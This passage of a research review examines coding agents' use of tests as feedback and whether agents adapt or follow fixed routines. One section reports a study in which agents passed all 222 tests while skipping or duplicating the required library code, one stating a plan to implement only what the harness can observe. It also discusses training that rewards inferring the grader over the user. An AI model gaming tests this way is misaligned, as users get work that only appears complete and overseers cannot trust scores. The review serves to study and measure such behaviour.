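Yang and colleagues' study also includes 93 computation tasks, such as processing data and solving numerical problems step by step. They gave Claude Code and Codex either their normal tools, mainly a command line, or a single tool called `execute_code`. On both the computation tasks and the SWE-bench issues, pass rates with the single tool were within three points of those with the cheaper of the other two tool sets. The single tool cut Claude Code's costs by about 25% on the computation tasks. It cut Codex's costs by about 20% on the SWE-bench issues, because Codex combined several look-ups into one script and kept the output short.

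Every agent in that study could run code, so the results concern which tools to provide, not whether agents need to run code. Measuring the value of running code for numerical work would require testing an agent that can write a program but must work out the answer without running it.

In machine-learning engineering, an agent might try several ways to train a model and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) explains that most such agents run every candidate. It also cites studies in which language models picked the better of two solutions more often than chance, but far from perfectly. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) identifies these runs as a bottleneck and uses predictions to avoid some of them.

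Prediction can help an agent discard weak candidates, but running them is still useful when two look about equally good and the difference in score justifies the computing time. A run measures something close to the final score, so the agent relies much less on guessing the task's requirements correctly than it does when it writes a test for a bug fix.

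## Can test results stand in for reward during a task?

A coding agent sees its score only after it stops, unlike a bandit player, who sees a reward after every pull. An in-episode reward proxy is a signal available during the task that correlates with the final reward. The agent needs one to judge its progress as it works, and a passing test is the obvious candidate.

### Scores that only the trainer uses

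Trainers can also add detail to a late pass-or-fail reward, but this usually doesn't help an agent in the middle of a task. Shum and colleagues trained a grader, a language model that reads the record of a finished attempt and judges whether it solved the issue. If s is the grader's probability of "yes", the reward is 1 + s for an attempt that resolves the issue, s for one that ends with a wrong patch, and s − 0.5 for an unfinished one. The grader can therefore rank attempts at a task even when all of them fail, which tests alone can't do.

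A model trained with both tests and the grader resolved 54.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and one trained with tests alone resolved 51.8%. That difference of 15 issues in 500 could be due to chance, but the first model also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks.

A grader that is good at choosing among finished attempts can still be bad for training. Shum and colleagues compared two graders that raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points when they picked the best of several attempts. The second was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and its scores were a poor match for the real chance of success. Training with the second grader became unstable and eventually collapsed.

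*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores each finished attempt against a rubric specific to its issue, which can list the files that should change and a reasonable number of steps. If s is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, and γ is a constant above one half, a passing attempt earns γ + (1 − γ)s and a failing one earns (1 − γ)s. Every passing attempt therefore earns more than any failing one. With γ = 0.6, for example, passes earn at least 0.6 and failures at most 0.4.

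These scores affect which habits training strengthens, but the agent can't use them as evidence about its current task because the trainer computes them after the attempt ends. Han and colleagues do reuse their scorer after training, to choose among several actions the agent proposes at each step. In that role the scorer adds another model's judgement, whereas running a test produces new evidence about what the code does.

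### How much does a passing test show?

A test is a good proxy if correct patches pass it much more often than incorrect ones. Let p be the probability that a patch is correct before the test, t the pass rate for correct patches, and f the pass rate for incorrect patches. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patch is correct after a pass is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

A pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by t/f. If this ratio equals 1, the agent learns nothing from a pass.

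Claude Code's results in Lin and colleagues' experiment provide realistic values for two of these numbers. It solved about 65% of the issues, so p = 0.65, and on 81% of the issues that it tested and still failed, at least one of its test runs had passed, so f = 0.81. No matching figure is available for correct patches, so assume that t = 0.95. A pass then gives

(0.65 × 0.95) / (0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.81) ≈ 0.69

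The agent's confidence should therefore rise only from 0.65 to 0.69. In the two-armed bandit, a win is four times as likely from the better arm as from the worse one. Here a pass is only 1.17 times as likely from a correct patch as from an incorrect one. The agent would need about nine passes, from tests with independent errors, to learn as much as the bandit player learns from one win. (The 81% is a lenient count, so the agent's best single test may be better than this.)

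A failure is stronger evidence and lowers the probability to 0.33, but only about one patch in ten fails. That limits the benefit, because an agent usually submits after a pass, so a test changes the outcome mainly when it fails. Suppose the agent revises its patch once after a failure, and that the revision repairs 40% of incorrect patches and spoils 40% of correct ones. These rates are invented. The success rate then changes by

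0.4 × [(1 − p)(1 − f) − p(1 − t)]

The table applies this to four tests, with p = 0.65 throughout.

| Test | Pass rate, correct patches | Pass rate, incorrect patches | Probability correct after a pass | Probability correct after a failure | Change in success, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the agent's own | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.33 | +1.4 |
| Sharper | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.13 | +7.1 |
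| Very sharp | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 | +11.3 |
| Misdirected | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.61 | −4.6 |

A sharper test helps because it catches more of the incorrect patches. The misdirected test checks for behaviour that the issue doesn't require, so half of the correct patches fail it. Passing this test is slightly stronger evidence that a patch is correct than a pass in the first row, but 61% of the patches that fail are correct, and the agent breaks many of them by revising them.

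If an agent knew how unreliable the misdirected test was, it would ignore the test's failures and lose only the time spent running it. The harm comes from trusting the test too much, so an agent also needs a good estimate of a proxy's quality to use it well.

### When the tests come with the problem

Programming contests usually provide a few public example tests with each problem. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used these to study whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to learn from test output. The model writes a program, and if it fails any public test, the errors and wrong outputs go into the conversation. The model gets up to three tries. The reward is 1 if the final program passes all the public tests and a separate set of private tests, and −1 otherwise. Without the private tests, the model could earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the error messages.

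The table shows the percentage of contest problems solved with three independent tries, from which the experimenters selected one program, and with three successive tries with feedback.

| Model | Independent tries | Tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

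Before training, the models did about as well without feedback as with it. They often resubmitted the same program, even after feedback showed its errors. After training, both did much better with feedback. The larger model also improved on independent tries, so part of its improvement came from writing better programs in general. When Gehring and colleagues trained the larger model to answer in a single try and then gave it feedback, it solved 32.9% of the problems. Practice with feedback therefore contributed a good part of the gain.

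The researchers also gave the trained models uninformative feedback, taken from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models repaired far fewer of their errors. Their chance of solving a problem in one conversation fell, and the drop was larger when they had more tries. The chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. Without useful feedback, the models seem to have fallen back on trying a variety of programs.

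This ablation removed the content of the feedback, but a model that was asked to try again could still infer that its last program had failed, because a conversation ended as soon as a program passed the public tests. The models' worse results therefore show that they used the details of the errors as well as the fact of failure.

The Llama models are old, and contest problems are a favourable case because they state the whole requirement and supply tests for it. In software repair, the agent normally has to write its own test for the issue, and later work has found that the benefit then depends heavily on who writes the test.

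### When the agent has to write the tests

When the same agent writes the patch and the test, both can be based on the same misreading of the issue, and more tests from that agent may not expose the mistake.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, divide the work between two agents:

1. A test agent reads the issue and the buggy code and writes a test, without seeing any patch. It can submit up to five versions, and the system keeps the first valid one that fails on the buggy code.
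2. A repair agent works on the issue separately and produces a first patch.
3. The system runs the test on the patch. If the patch passes, the system submits it immediately.
4. If the patch fails, the repair agent receives the output and can revise the code up to five times or submit it anyway. It can't read or change the test.

If the test agent never produces a test that fails on the buggy code, the first patch goes straight to the official hidden tests.

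In one Django task, a function should raise an error if a certain argument has the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so it raised no error for an empty list. The separate test included this case, and its output led the repair agent to correct the condition.

Tao and colleagues compared tests from several sources. They also tried privileged feedback from the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests, which a deployed agent would not have. GPT-5.6 ran without extra training, while Qwen, a smaller open model, ran with and without training for these roles. The figures are percentages of issues resolved, averaged over three repair runs.

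| Repair agent and benchmark | No test | Untrained Qwen's tests | Trained Qwen's tests | GPT-5.6's tests | Privileged tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Verified | 81.5 | not tested | not tested | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, Pro | 61.6 | not tested | not tested | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| Untrained Qwen, Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Trained Qwen, Verified | 68.3 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 77.6 |

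On Verified, GPT-5.6 gained 4.2 points from its own tests, about half of the 8.2 it gained from the privileged ones. On SWE-bench Pro, it gained only 0.7 points from its own tests, compared with 11.8 from the privileged ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test covers too little of what a Pro task requires. The median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests and the average is about 14, compared with a median of one and an average of about 3 on Verified. Their explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. On Pro, at least, GPT-5.6's own tests were a poor substitute for the real reward, even though the agent could use better feedback well.

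Untrained Qwen lost 3.9 points when it used its own tests and gained 4.1 when it used GPT-5.6's. The system submits a patch as soon as it passes, so a test can change the average result only by prompting a revision. Apart from chance variation between runs, the loss must mean that revisions broke more patches than they fixed, as with the misdirected test in the worked example.

A separate measure of test quality supports this explanation. A good test should fail on the buggy code and pass once the original fix is applied. Untrained Qwen produced such a test for 22.2% of the issues and GPT-5.6 for 87.8%. The system doesn't check a test against the original fix before using it, since a deployed agent wouldn't have that fix. A test that fails on the buggy code can therefore enter the repair loop even if it checks for the wrong behaviour.

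The agents with feedback also used more computation than those without it. This can't fully explain their gains, because untrained Qwen was allowed the same amount of revision using its own tests and did worse. But the gains in the table would probably be smaller against an agent that used the same computation differently, such as for several independent attempts.

### Training agents to write and use tests

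Tao and colleagues trained Qwen's test agent to write better tests. It first learned to imitate 5,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, which raised the share of good tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Imitating 10,000 attempts brought no further gain. They then trained the 5,000-attempt version with reinforcement learning, which raised the share to 62.2%.

The reward came from running each test on the buggy code, the original fix, and up to eight other patches that the researchers already knew to be correct or incorrect. A test received no reward if it passed on the buggy code or failed on the original fix. Otherwise, its reward ranged from 0.2 to 1, depending on the average of the share of correct patches that passed and the share of incorrect patches that failed. In the notation above, this average is (t + 1 − f)/2, so the training directly rewarded tests for being good proxies.

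The test agent's skill carried over unevenly to other programming languages. After training only on Python, it wrote good tests for 66.7% of the Rust issues but 2.4% of the Java ones.

The repair agent trained separately, with feedback from one privileged test whose code it could not read. It earned a reward of 1.5 if its first patch passed both that test and the full hidden suite, and 1 if it needed a revision. A patch that passed the privileged test but failed the full suite earned only 0.2. As in Gehring and colleagues' experiment, the agent could learn from test feedback but couldn't earn most of the reward by passing only the test that provided it.

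Tao and colleagues also trained a repair agent without feedback, to see what practice with feedback added. This agent resolved 68.7% of the Verified issues with its first patches and 70.3% after it received feedback from the trained test agent. The agent that had practised with feedback rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. The two agents started at almost the same rate, so the larger gain suggests that practice improved the second agent's use of feedback, although the final rates differ by only 2.3 points.

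Training with generated tests instead of the privileged ones gave a lower final rate, 70.9%. In that version, the generated tests sometimes rejected a correct patch, which then earned only 0.1. When a proxy is part of the reward, its errors affect what the agent learns as well as what it does on one task.

### When passing the tests replaces the request

A correct and fairly thorough set of tests can still miss something the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave coding agents a task with such tests. The agents had to rebuild a data table from the web framework React as a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. They had access to the React version, which served as the specification.

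A suite of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the old one. The instructions required a reusable library, but a library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests operated a small demonstration app. The app could pass every test by using a correct library, but it could also pass with its own copy of the code, because the tests didn't check for a reusable library.

Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and ran each model three times under three conditions. In the first, agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code, and the instructions described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, agents also had access to the tests, but the instructions did not include that warning.

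Agents without access to the tests built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. Of the twelve runs with access, one never used the tests and scored 161. The other eleven scored 221 or 222.

The researchers then checked whether the app used the library for four features, including sorting and column resizing. In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the library lacked at least one feature or the app used its own version instead. This happened in all five GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests, including two with the warning, and in two of the six Claude runs, both without the warning. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

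To confirm their finding, Ma and colleagues disabled library functions and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run whose app did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The comparison with the first condition is imperfect because no agent in that condition built a demonstration app. The researchers wrote apps that used each library, so the agents had no app in which to duplicate its features. Still, their libraries contained all four features, while some of the high-scoring runs left features out. Claude's other habits also changed. Its three runs without access to the tests each included a package ready for publication and 10 or 11 files of its own tests, while none of its six runs with access included either.

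The study covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. Access to the tests also helped, since the agents without it left 33 to 74 behaviours missing or wrong. The tests revealed those gaps but couldn't show whether the library was usable.

The result also makes a proxy harder to measure, because the pass rate for incorrect work, f, depends on how the agent produced that work as well as on the test. Few deliverables without a working library would reach 222 by accident. But an agent working directly towards the score may find a way to do it, so a high score from that agent is weaker evidence that the user got what they asked for. Deng and colleagues' timing-only agent found a similar shortcut by reusing saved results.

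### Inferring the grader instead of the user

What the grader checks can be a hidden variable. If the checks vary between tasks and the agent can observe evidence of them, training rewards the agent for inferring them. Training rewards the agent for inferring the user's wishes only to the extent that the checks reflect those wishes.

Suppose the same patch satisfies both the user and the grader on 95% of tasks. On the other 5%, the agent can find out what each requires, and the requirements conflict. An agent that always follows the user gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that always follows the grader gets 1. Training therefore favours the agent that follows the grader, but a developer could easily mistake it for the one that follows the user, because the two behave identically on 95% of tasks.

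In software repair, the two inferences usually involve the same work. An agent that reads the neighbouring code to decide which error message to use is working out both what the maintainers want and what the hidden tests will accept. Developers can tell which one the agent is following only when the two differ, as in the data-table task. In one run of that task, GPT-5.5's stated plan was to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how its scorer worked.

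Trainers can reduce the incentive by hiding evidence about the grader. Gehring and colleagues used private tests, and Tao and colleagues concealed the test's code. Hiding the code may not be enough, since Ma and colleagues' agents saw only names and results. An agent with no evidence about a particular grader can also rely on what graders usually check. If training tasks nearly always reward working behaviour and ignore whether other programmers can reuse the code, the agent can learn a habit of neglecting reuse that requires no inference during the task.

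Ma and colleagues studied finished agents and did not train them further. The agents may have worked towards the tests because earlier training rewarded this, or because the tests were the clearest sign of progress available to them. The researchers leave the cause open. Running the same audit on one model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations.

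## Do coding agents follow a fixed routine or adapt to what they find?

An agent that runs a test after every edit may use the result to rethink the bug, or it may run the test only because it always does. In a fixed routine, the choice and order of steps hardly depend on earlier results, whereas an adaptive agent may use those results to change its next query, its hypothesis about the bug, or when it stops. Both kinds of agent can issue the same commands in the same order, so it is rarely possible to tell them apart from the record of a single attempt.

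### When a routine is the best policy

A fixed plan does as well as any other policy if the same look-ups always reveal what the agent needs, as with the customer returning shoes. A routine therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training failed.

Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of four files, and the fix is obvious to any agent that reads the right one. An agent with a fixed routine reads all four files and then makes the edit. An adaptive agent stops reading when it finds the bug, after 2.5 files on average. Both fix every bug, so they earn the same pass-or-fail reward. The adaptive agent takes 1.5 fewer steps on average, which gains it at most 0.05 points under Golubev and colleagues' length penalty.

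Adapting helps much more when each result narrows down where to look next. Suppose every file refers to ten others, its contents show which one matters, and the fault is three references from the starting file. An adaptive agent opens three more files, while an agent following a fixed plan can't choose among the references and may have to open 1,110, more than any episode allows.

Real repositories contain both situations. Training mostly on bugs like the first one gives an agent little incentive to learn more than a fixed routine, even if the agent reads every file carefully.

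### What the records of attempts show

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) examined the step-by-step records of three agents. RepairAgent fixes bugs in Java projects, while AutoCodeRover and OpenHands worked on SWE-bench Lite. The sample contained 40 randomly chosen attempts per agent, about ten of them successful, for a total of 120 attempts and 2,822 steps.

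The agents worked in a broadly similar order from one attempt to the next. In the first fifth of an attempt, OpenHands spent half of its steps exploring and searching. In the last fifth, it spent 75% of its steps reproducing the issue, writing fixes and running tests. AutoCodeRover also located the code before changing it. RepairAgent started on fixes and tests sooner, spending half of its early steps on them. Li and colleagues summarize the pattern as three recurring stages: localization, editing and test execution.

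These stages are weak evidence of whether the agents adapt, because an agent has to find code before it can edit it, and developers often prescribe the order. AutoCodeRover is designed to search, locate and fix, and the SWE-agent prompt recommends exploring, reproducing the error, editing, rerunning the test and checking edge cases. Adaptation would have to show up within the stages, for example in which file the agent opens after a search.

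Bouzenia and Pradel therefore also labelled how each step related to the one before. The table gives the percentage of results that had little or no effect on the next action and the percentage of actions that repeated the previous one.

| Agent | No effect, successful attempts | No effect, failed attempts | Repeated action, successful attempts | Repeated action, failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
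| RepairAgent | 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| OpenHands | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 21.7 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

Every agent ignored results and repeated itself more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. In one failed step, the output showed that RepairAgent's last fix had been empty, but instead of supplying a fix, the agent analysed the code with the idea of changing empty function arguments.

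For RepairAgent and OpenHands, more than 93% of results were labelled as influencing the next action, even in failed attempts. An agent following a fixed routine could also get most of these labels, so they are not strong evidence of adaptation. A result counts as influential if the agent copies an error message into its next search, or if it stops because its fix worked. A fixed plan can include copying values, and "stop when the tests pass" is a rule that an agent can apply to every task without learning anything about the bug. The labels also cover only neighbouring steps, so they miss cases where an agent returns to a clue ten steps later. The figures for successful attempts are rough because there were about ten per agent.

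Later studies have mostly compared the length of successful and failed attempts, assuming that an agent that can't adapt will continue without making progress. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) examined OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, and concluded that long and variable attempts often signal failure and that agents need to abandon unproductive searches. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), failed attempts in that study were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. But OpenHands ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Prometheus on DeepSeek-V3, so differences between the two could come from the scaffold or the model.

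Length is a poor measure of adaptation for other reasons too. RepairAgent's failed attempts averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22, but 40 is its limit, so the difference mainly shows that it keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of steps. Harder tasks also take longer whatever the outcome. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that every agent it examined on SWE-bench Verified took longer when it failed, by 14% to 112%. But when it compared successes and failures within each of 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successes took longer, by about 10%.

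That comparison holds the task constant but not the agent. The successes at a given task may come from stronger agents, which may also investigate for longer. Step counts alone also can't distinguish some successes from failures. In one pair of attempts at the same task, both agents took 32 steps, but only one succeeded. The other, SWE-agent with GPT-4, skipped exploration and alternated between patching and checking without recovering.

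An agent that changes course is adapting only if the change fits the evidence. Liu and colleagues found that some agents got stuck repeating themselves, while others responded to a failed attempt by jumping to an unrelated approach. An agent that jumps this way reacts to the failure but ignores what it revealed about the bug.

### A fixed pipeline that kept up with the agents

A system can do well on these tasks without choosing its own steps, which suggests that adaptation doesn't matter a great deal in them. *Agentless* (2024) uses a fixed sequence of three phases: localization, repair and patch validation. A language model does the work within each phase but doesn't choose what to do next. The system solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32%), the best result among open-source agents at the time, at an average cost of $0.70.

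Agentless still uses what it finds, since its repair phase works on the code that its localization phase selected, and test results help it choose among candidate patches. It is therefore close to the fixed plan described earlier. Its success shows that such a plan could match the agents of 2024, but those agents may have been far from making the best possible use of feedback.

In Liu and colleagues' data, Agentless, which follows a fixed pipeline, solved 50.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same model, two agents that choose their own steps solved 53.0% (OpenHands) and 49.0% (a simpler agent built by Anthropic). However, Agentless normally generates 40 candidate patches and 40 tests per issue and then picks a patch, while each agent submits the result of one attempt. Generating many candidates may have made up for some of what Agentless lost by following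 a fixed order.

Despite the similar totals, Agentless solved 30 issues that neither agent did. On issues where the original fix changed several files, OpenHands solved 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Anthropic's agent 11.3%. Only 6 of Agentless's 497 patches changed more than one file. Choosing its own steps seems to have helped OpenHands with these larger fixes, but Anthropic's agent had the same freedom and did worse than the Agentless pipeline.

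Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, asked whether a model could learn the skills in a pipeline and then use them as a free agent. They trained a model with 72 billion weights in these steps:

1. The model continued its pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, mostly drawn from GitHub issues and code changes. The researchers excluded the repositories in SWE-bench Verified.
2. It imitated a reasoning model's worked examples of finding files, fixing bugs and writing tests.
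3. It practised editing code through reinforcement learning, with a pass-or-fail reward. The prompt already contained the full text of the files to work on, so the model had nothing to look up.
4. To become an agent, it imitated 5,016 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the SWE-agent scaffold.

After the third step, the model solved 60.4% of Verified issues in a pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests, and 48.0% with one of each. After the fourth, it solved 48.6% as an agent in a single attempt. The pipeline scored much higher than the agent only when it had the extra patches and tests.

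The earlier training greatly reduced the data needed to train the agent. With only 100 recorded attempts, the pipeline-trained model matched the best single-attempt score that the original base model reached as an agent with about 48 times as much data. A large part of a coding agent's success can therefore come from practice on separate, single-answer tasks, in which the model never has to decide what to investigate.

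The agent format did have more potential. Given ten attempts as an agent, the model solved 74.0% of the issues at least once, but the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. The pipeline-trained agent also kept solving more issues past 70 turns, while an agent built on the base model stopped improving at about 50 turns.

Yang and colleagues also checked how much the agents achieved after their first fix. They had another model mark the point in each record where the agent had finished its first fix but not yet rerun its test. Over three runs of the 500 issues, the pipeline-trained agent had 605 correct patches at that point and 718 at the end, a gain of 113. The agent built on the base model went from 484 to 578, a gain of 94.

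In both cases, the number of patches that were correct at the first fix was about 84% of the number correct at the end. Pipeline training improved the later work somewhat, raising the gain after the first fix from 9% of the patches still wrong at that point for the base model to 13% for the trained one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to better reflection, but they caution that the measure also includes the agent's test-writing. The first fix may also have drawn on feedback, since the recommended workflow has the agent reproduce the error before editing. Even so, most successful attempts didn't depend on what the agent learned from testing its patch.

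By 2025, fixed pipelines no longer held the top scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Yang and colleagues list 60.4% for the best pipeline and 72.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet running as an agent in a single attempt. These results used different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much an agent gains by choosing its own steps. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, reviewed 80 systems and found both fixed workflows and free agents, with no architecture consistently ahead. A fair test today would run the same current model as a pipeline and as a free agent, with equal computing budgets. It would also need harder tasks, since a free agent has few chances to gain from adapting when the fix is in a single file.

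### Agents that write their own tools

A more flexible agent could change its tools as well as its steps. In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) start an agent with only a command line and tell it that it can write Python scripts to help with the current task. After each command, they prompt the agent to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would be useful.

On SWE-bench Verified, tool-making raised the resolve rates of four models by 3.2 to 4.8 points over the same scaffold without it. Gemini 3 Pro reached the highest rate, 77.4%, up from 74.2%. On 50 randomly chosen issues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without making tools, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned them, and 76% with the repeated reminder. The reminder hardly changed the number of tools, which rose from 2.92 to 3.28 per issue. It may have helped by making the agent build more suitable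 tools, as Xia and colleagues believe, or by making it stop and think after each step. The gain from adding the reminder was also only six issues, so chance may account for part of it.

Some of the tools the agent creates recur across tasks. Xia and colleagues converted the text of each tool's script into a list of numbers and plotted similar scripts close together. Tools for editing, viewing and searching files formed clear groups, with some variation inside each. Part of this repetition comes from the prompt, which instructs the agent to create at least a simple editing tool.

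Other tools depend on the repository. In openlibrary, a project for cataloguing books, the agent wrote a script to display files in MARC, a format for library records. These files can be binary, so ordinary commands don't show their contents clearly. No general routine would include writing such a tool, and Xia and colleagues argue that the need for it becomes apparent only during the work.

The plot is weaker evidence than the example. Tools for openlibrary formed their own group, but a script that imports the project's own modules has unusual text even if it does an ordinary job. An agent could also choose a specialized tool from the issue text alone, for instance if it mentions MARC. The tools clearly vary with the task, but they may not vary with what the agent finds while working on it. To check, researchers could give the agent the same issue with the records stored in a different format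 and see whether it builds a different reader.

Prompting for flexibility can also lower an agent's success rate. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 issues because it didn't understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Records of ordinary attempts can't show what an agent would have done after a different result. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), which locates the points where successful and failed runs diverge, leaves the question of causes to future studies that intervene in the runs. The simplest intervention is to stop an agent at some history h, show it one of two observations, o or o′, and compare what it does next:

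D = ½ Σₐ |π(a | h, o) − π(a | h, o′)|

D is 0 if the observation makes no difference and 1 if the agent never takes the same action after both observations. Suppose that after a failing test, an agent edits the code 70% of the time, reads more 20% and submits 10%. After a passing test, it does these 10%, 10% and 80% of the time. D is then 0.7.

A simple routine of editing after a failure and submitting after a pass would also produce a high D. A better comparison uses two failures that point to different files. An agent that understands the output should edit a different file in each case, so researchers need to record each action's target as well as its type. They also need to repeat each continuation many times, because two small samples will differ by chance even after identical observations.

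Researchers can test this by replacing the agent's feedback with feedback from another task. An agent that follows a fixed sequence should behave much as before, while one that relies on the details should repair fewer errors or notice that the feedback doesn't match its task. Gehring and colleagues ran this test on programming-contest problems, and their trained models repaired far fewer errors. No equivalent test appears to have been published for agents that repair whole repositories.

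*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) makes a related swap with small language models, keeping the agent's action fixed and varying whether the observation reports failure, success or nothing. It uses two environments. The first is a simulated office with twelve tools, where tasks need two to four calls and the researchers alter correct calls to create twelve kinds of error. In the second, the agent writes short Python functions and receives the real error output.

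The paper studies how small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. In the Python tasks, error output can quote the faulty line, which could make the model more likely to write it again. Feedback can therefore change an agent's actions for the worse, so a large D shows useful adaptation only if the new action is also more likely to succeed.

Researchers can instead keep the prompt the same and change a hidden fact about the environment. The experiment with renamed repositories came close to this. Agents explored for longer, which suggests that what they find affects at least when they stop.

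Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in 37% to 50% of cases. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, over 90% of attempts showed the agent documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but agents used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer concludes that agents look for information they expect and rarely revise their strategy when they find something else. The tools in the scaffold, the amount of computation during the task and the training data all affected how often agents changed strategy in this way.

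An agent may also ignore a planted solution because it considers using it cheating or suspects a trap, and either would be a response to what it found. It can still solve the task in the ordinary way, so it doesn't have to change its plan to succeed. But Engländer also found that agents scored best on the unmodified benchmarks in the settings where they made most use of surprises, which is some evidence that this behaviour reflects a more general ability.

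A stricter test for coding agents would keep the issue text the same but change which patch is correct. Researchers could make two copies of a repository. In one, similar functions return an empty value when data is missing, and in the other they raise an error. The hidden tests for each copy would require the new code to follow that copy's convention.

If the agent submits the same patch in both copies, it is relying on memory or on a default. If the patches differ but the agent looked up the same things before writing them, a routine of looking and then acting explains the result. A test for adaptive search would need the convention in one copy to point elsewhere, for instance to a separate file that defines which error to raise. An adaptive agent would open that file only in the copy where it matters.

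## Can language-model agents discover hidden rules by experiment?

An agent that repairs software can often succeed by reading the code and remembering similar projects, so its success is weak evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar rule from the results of its own actions. Some researchers have built tasks in which the agent can succeed only by working out such a rule. The rule has to be new, or the model could recall it from training. It must not be stated in anything the agent can read, but the agent's actions must reveal it, and an agent that hasn't learned it should score badly. It also helps to compare the agent with a copy that has no memory of earlier attempts, because general good sense and luck can earn some points without knowledge of the rule.

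The simplest task of this kind is the bandit. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits, with the history of their pulls and payouts in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of each arm's results instead of the raw history. Those models are several generations old, and newer tests use harder tasks than bandits.

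### Working out a hidden function

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, tested 19 models available in the summer of 2025. Their benchmark, ORACLE (unrelated to ORACLE-SWE), has 96 environments, each with a hidden function. The model submits an input, sees the output, and repeats this for 10 or 20 turns. It must then predict the outputs for inputs it hasn't tried.

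OpenAI's o3 ranked first on five of the six task types with ten queries. The table compares the best model's accuracy with that of science and mathematics students, in percent, also with ten queries. (Against a game opponent, a query is a whole practice game, and each player got one.)

| What is hidden | Students, easy | Best model, easy | Students, hard | Best model, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
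| An algorithm | 96 | 78 | 3 | 53 |
| A logic circuit | 67 | 70 | 67 | 47 |
| The motion of objects | 100 | 62 | 100 | 27 |
| A cipher | 100 | 64 | 67 | 0 |
| The answer to a puzzle | 100 | 83 | 100 | 36 |
| A game opponent's strategy | 88 | 79 | 65 | 35 |

The human figures are rough because people tried only two to five environments in seven of the twelve comparisons. The models' clearest win was on hard algorithms, but this is the weakest evidence of discovery because the algorithms are famous ones such as heapsort. Yin and colleagues found that models recognized them after a few observations, which in Demski's terms means the models located a task they already knew.

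One of the game opponents plays rock half the time and scissors half the time, so a player who always chooses rock never loses. Playing against it is similar to a bandit problem but easier, because the player sees the opponent's move and can work out what all three choices would have earned. Almost every model, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to beat it after two practice games.

### Were the models asking the wrong questions?

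If a task has H possible rules and each query can return one of Y answers, no method can always find the rule in fewer than log₂H / log₂Y queries. A circuit with four inputs and eight gates has about 10¹² possible designs, or 40 bits of uncertainty. Each query returns eight bits, one per gate, so the model needs at least five queries. A cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute needs only one query, because a message containing every letter reveals the whole rule.

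Models often chose their queries badly. Given a zigzag cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro used four of its ten queries on the single letters a, b, c and z. A zigzag cipher normally rearranges the letters of a message, so a one-letter message comes back unchanged whatever the exact rule is. The model got every test question wrong.

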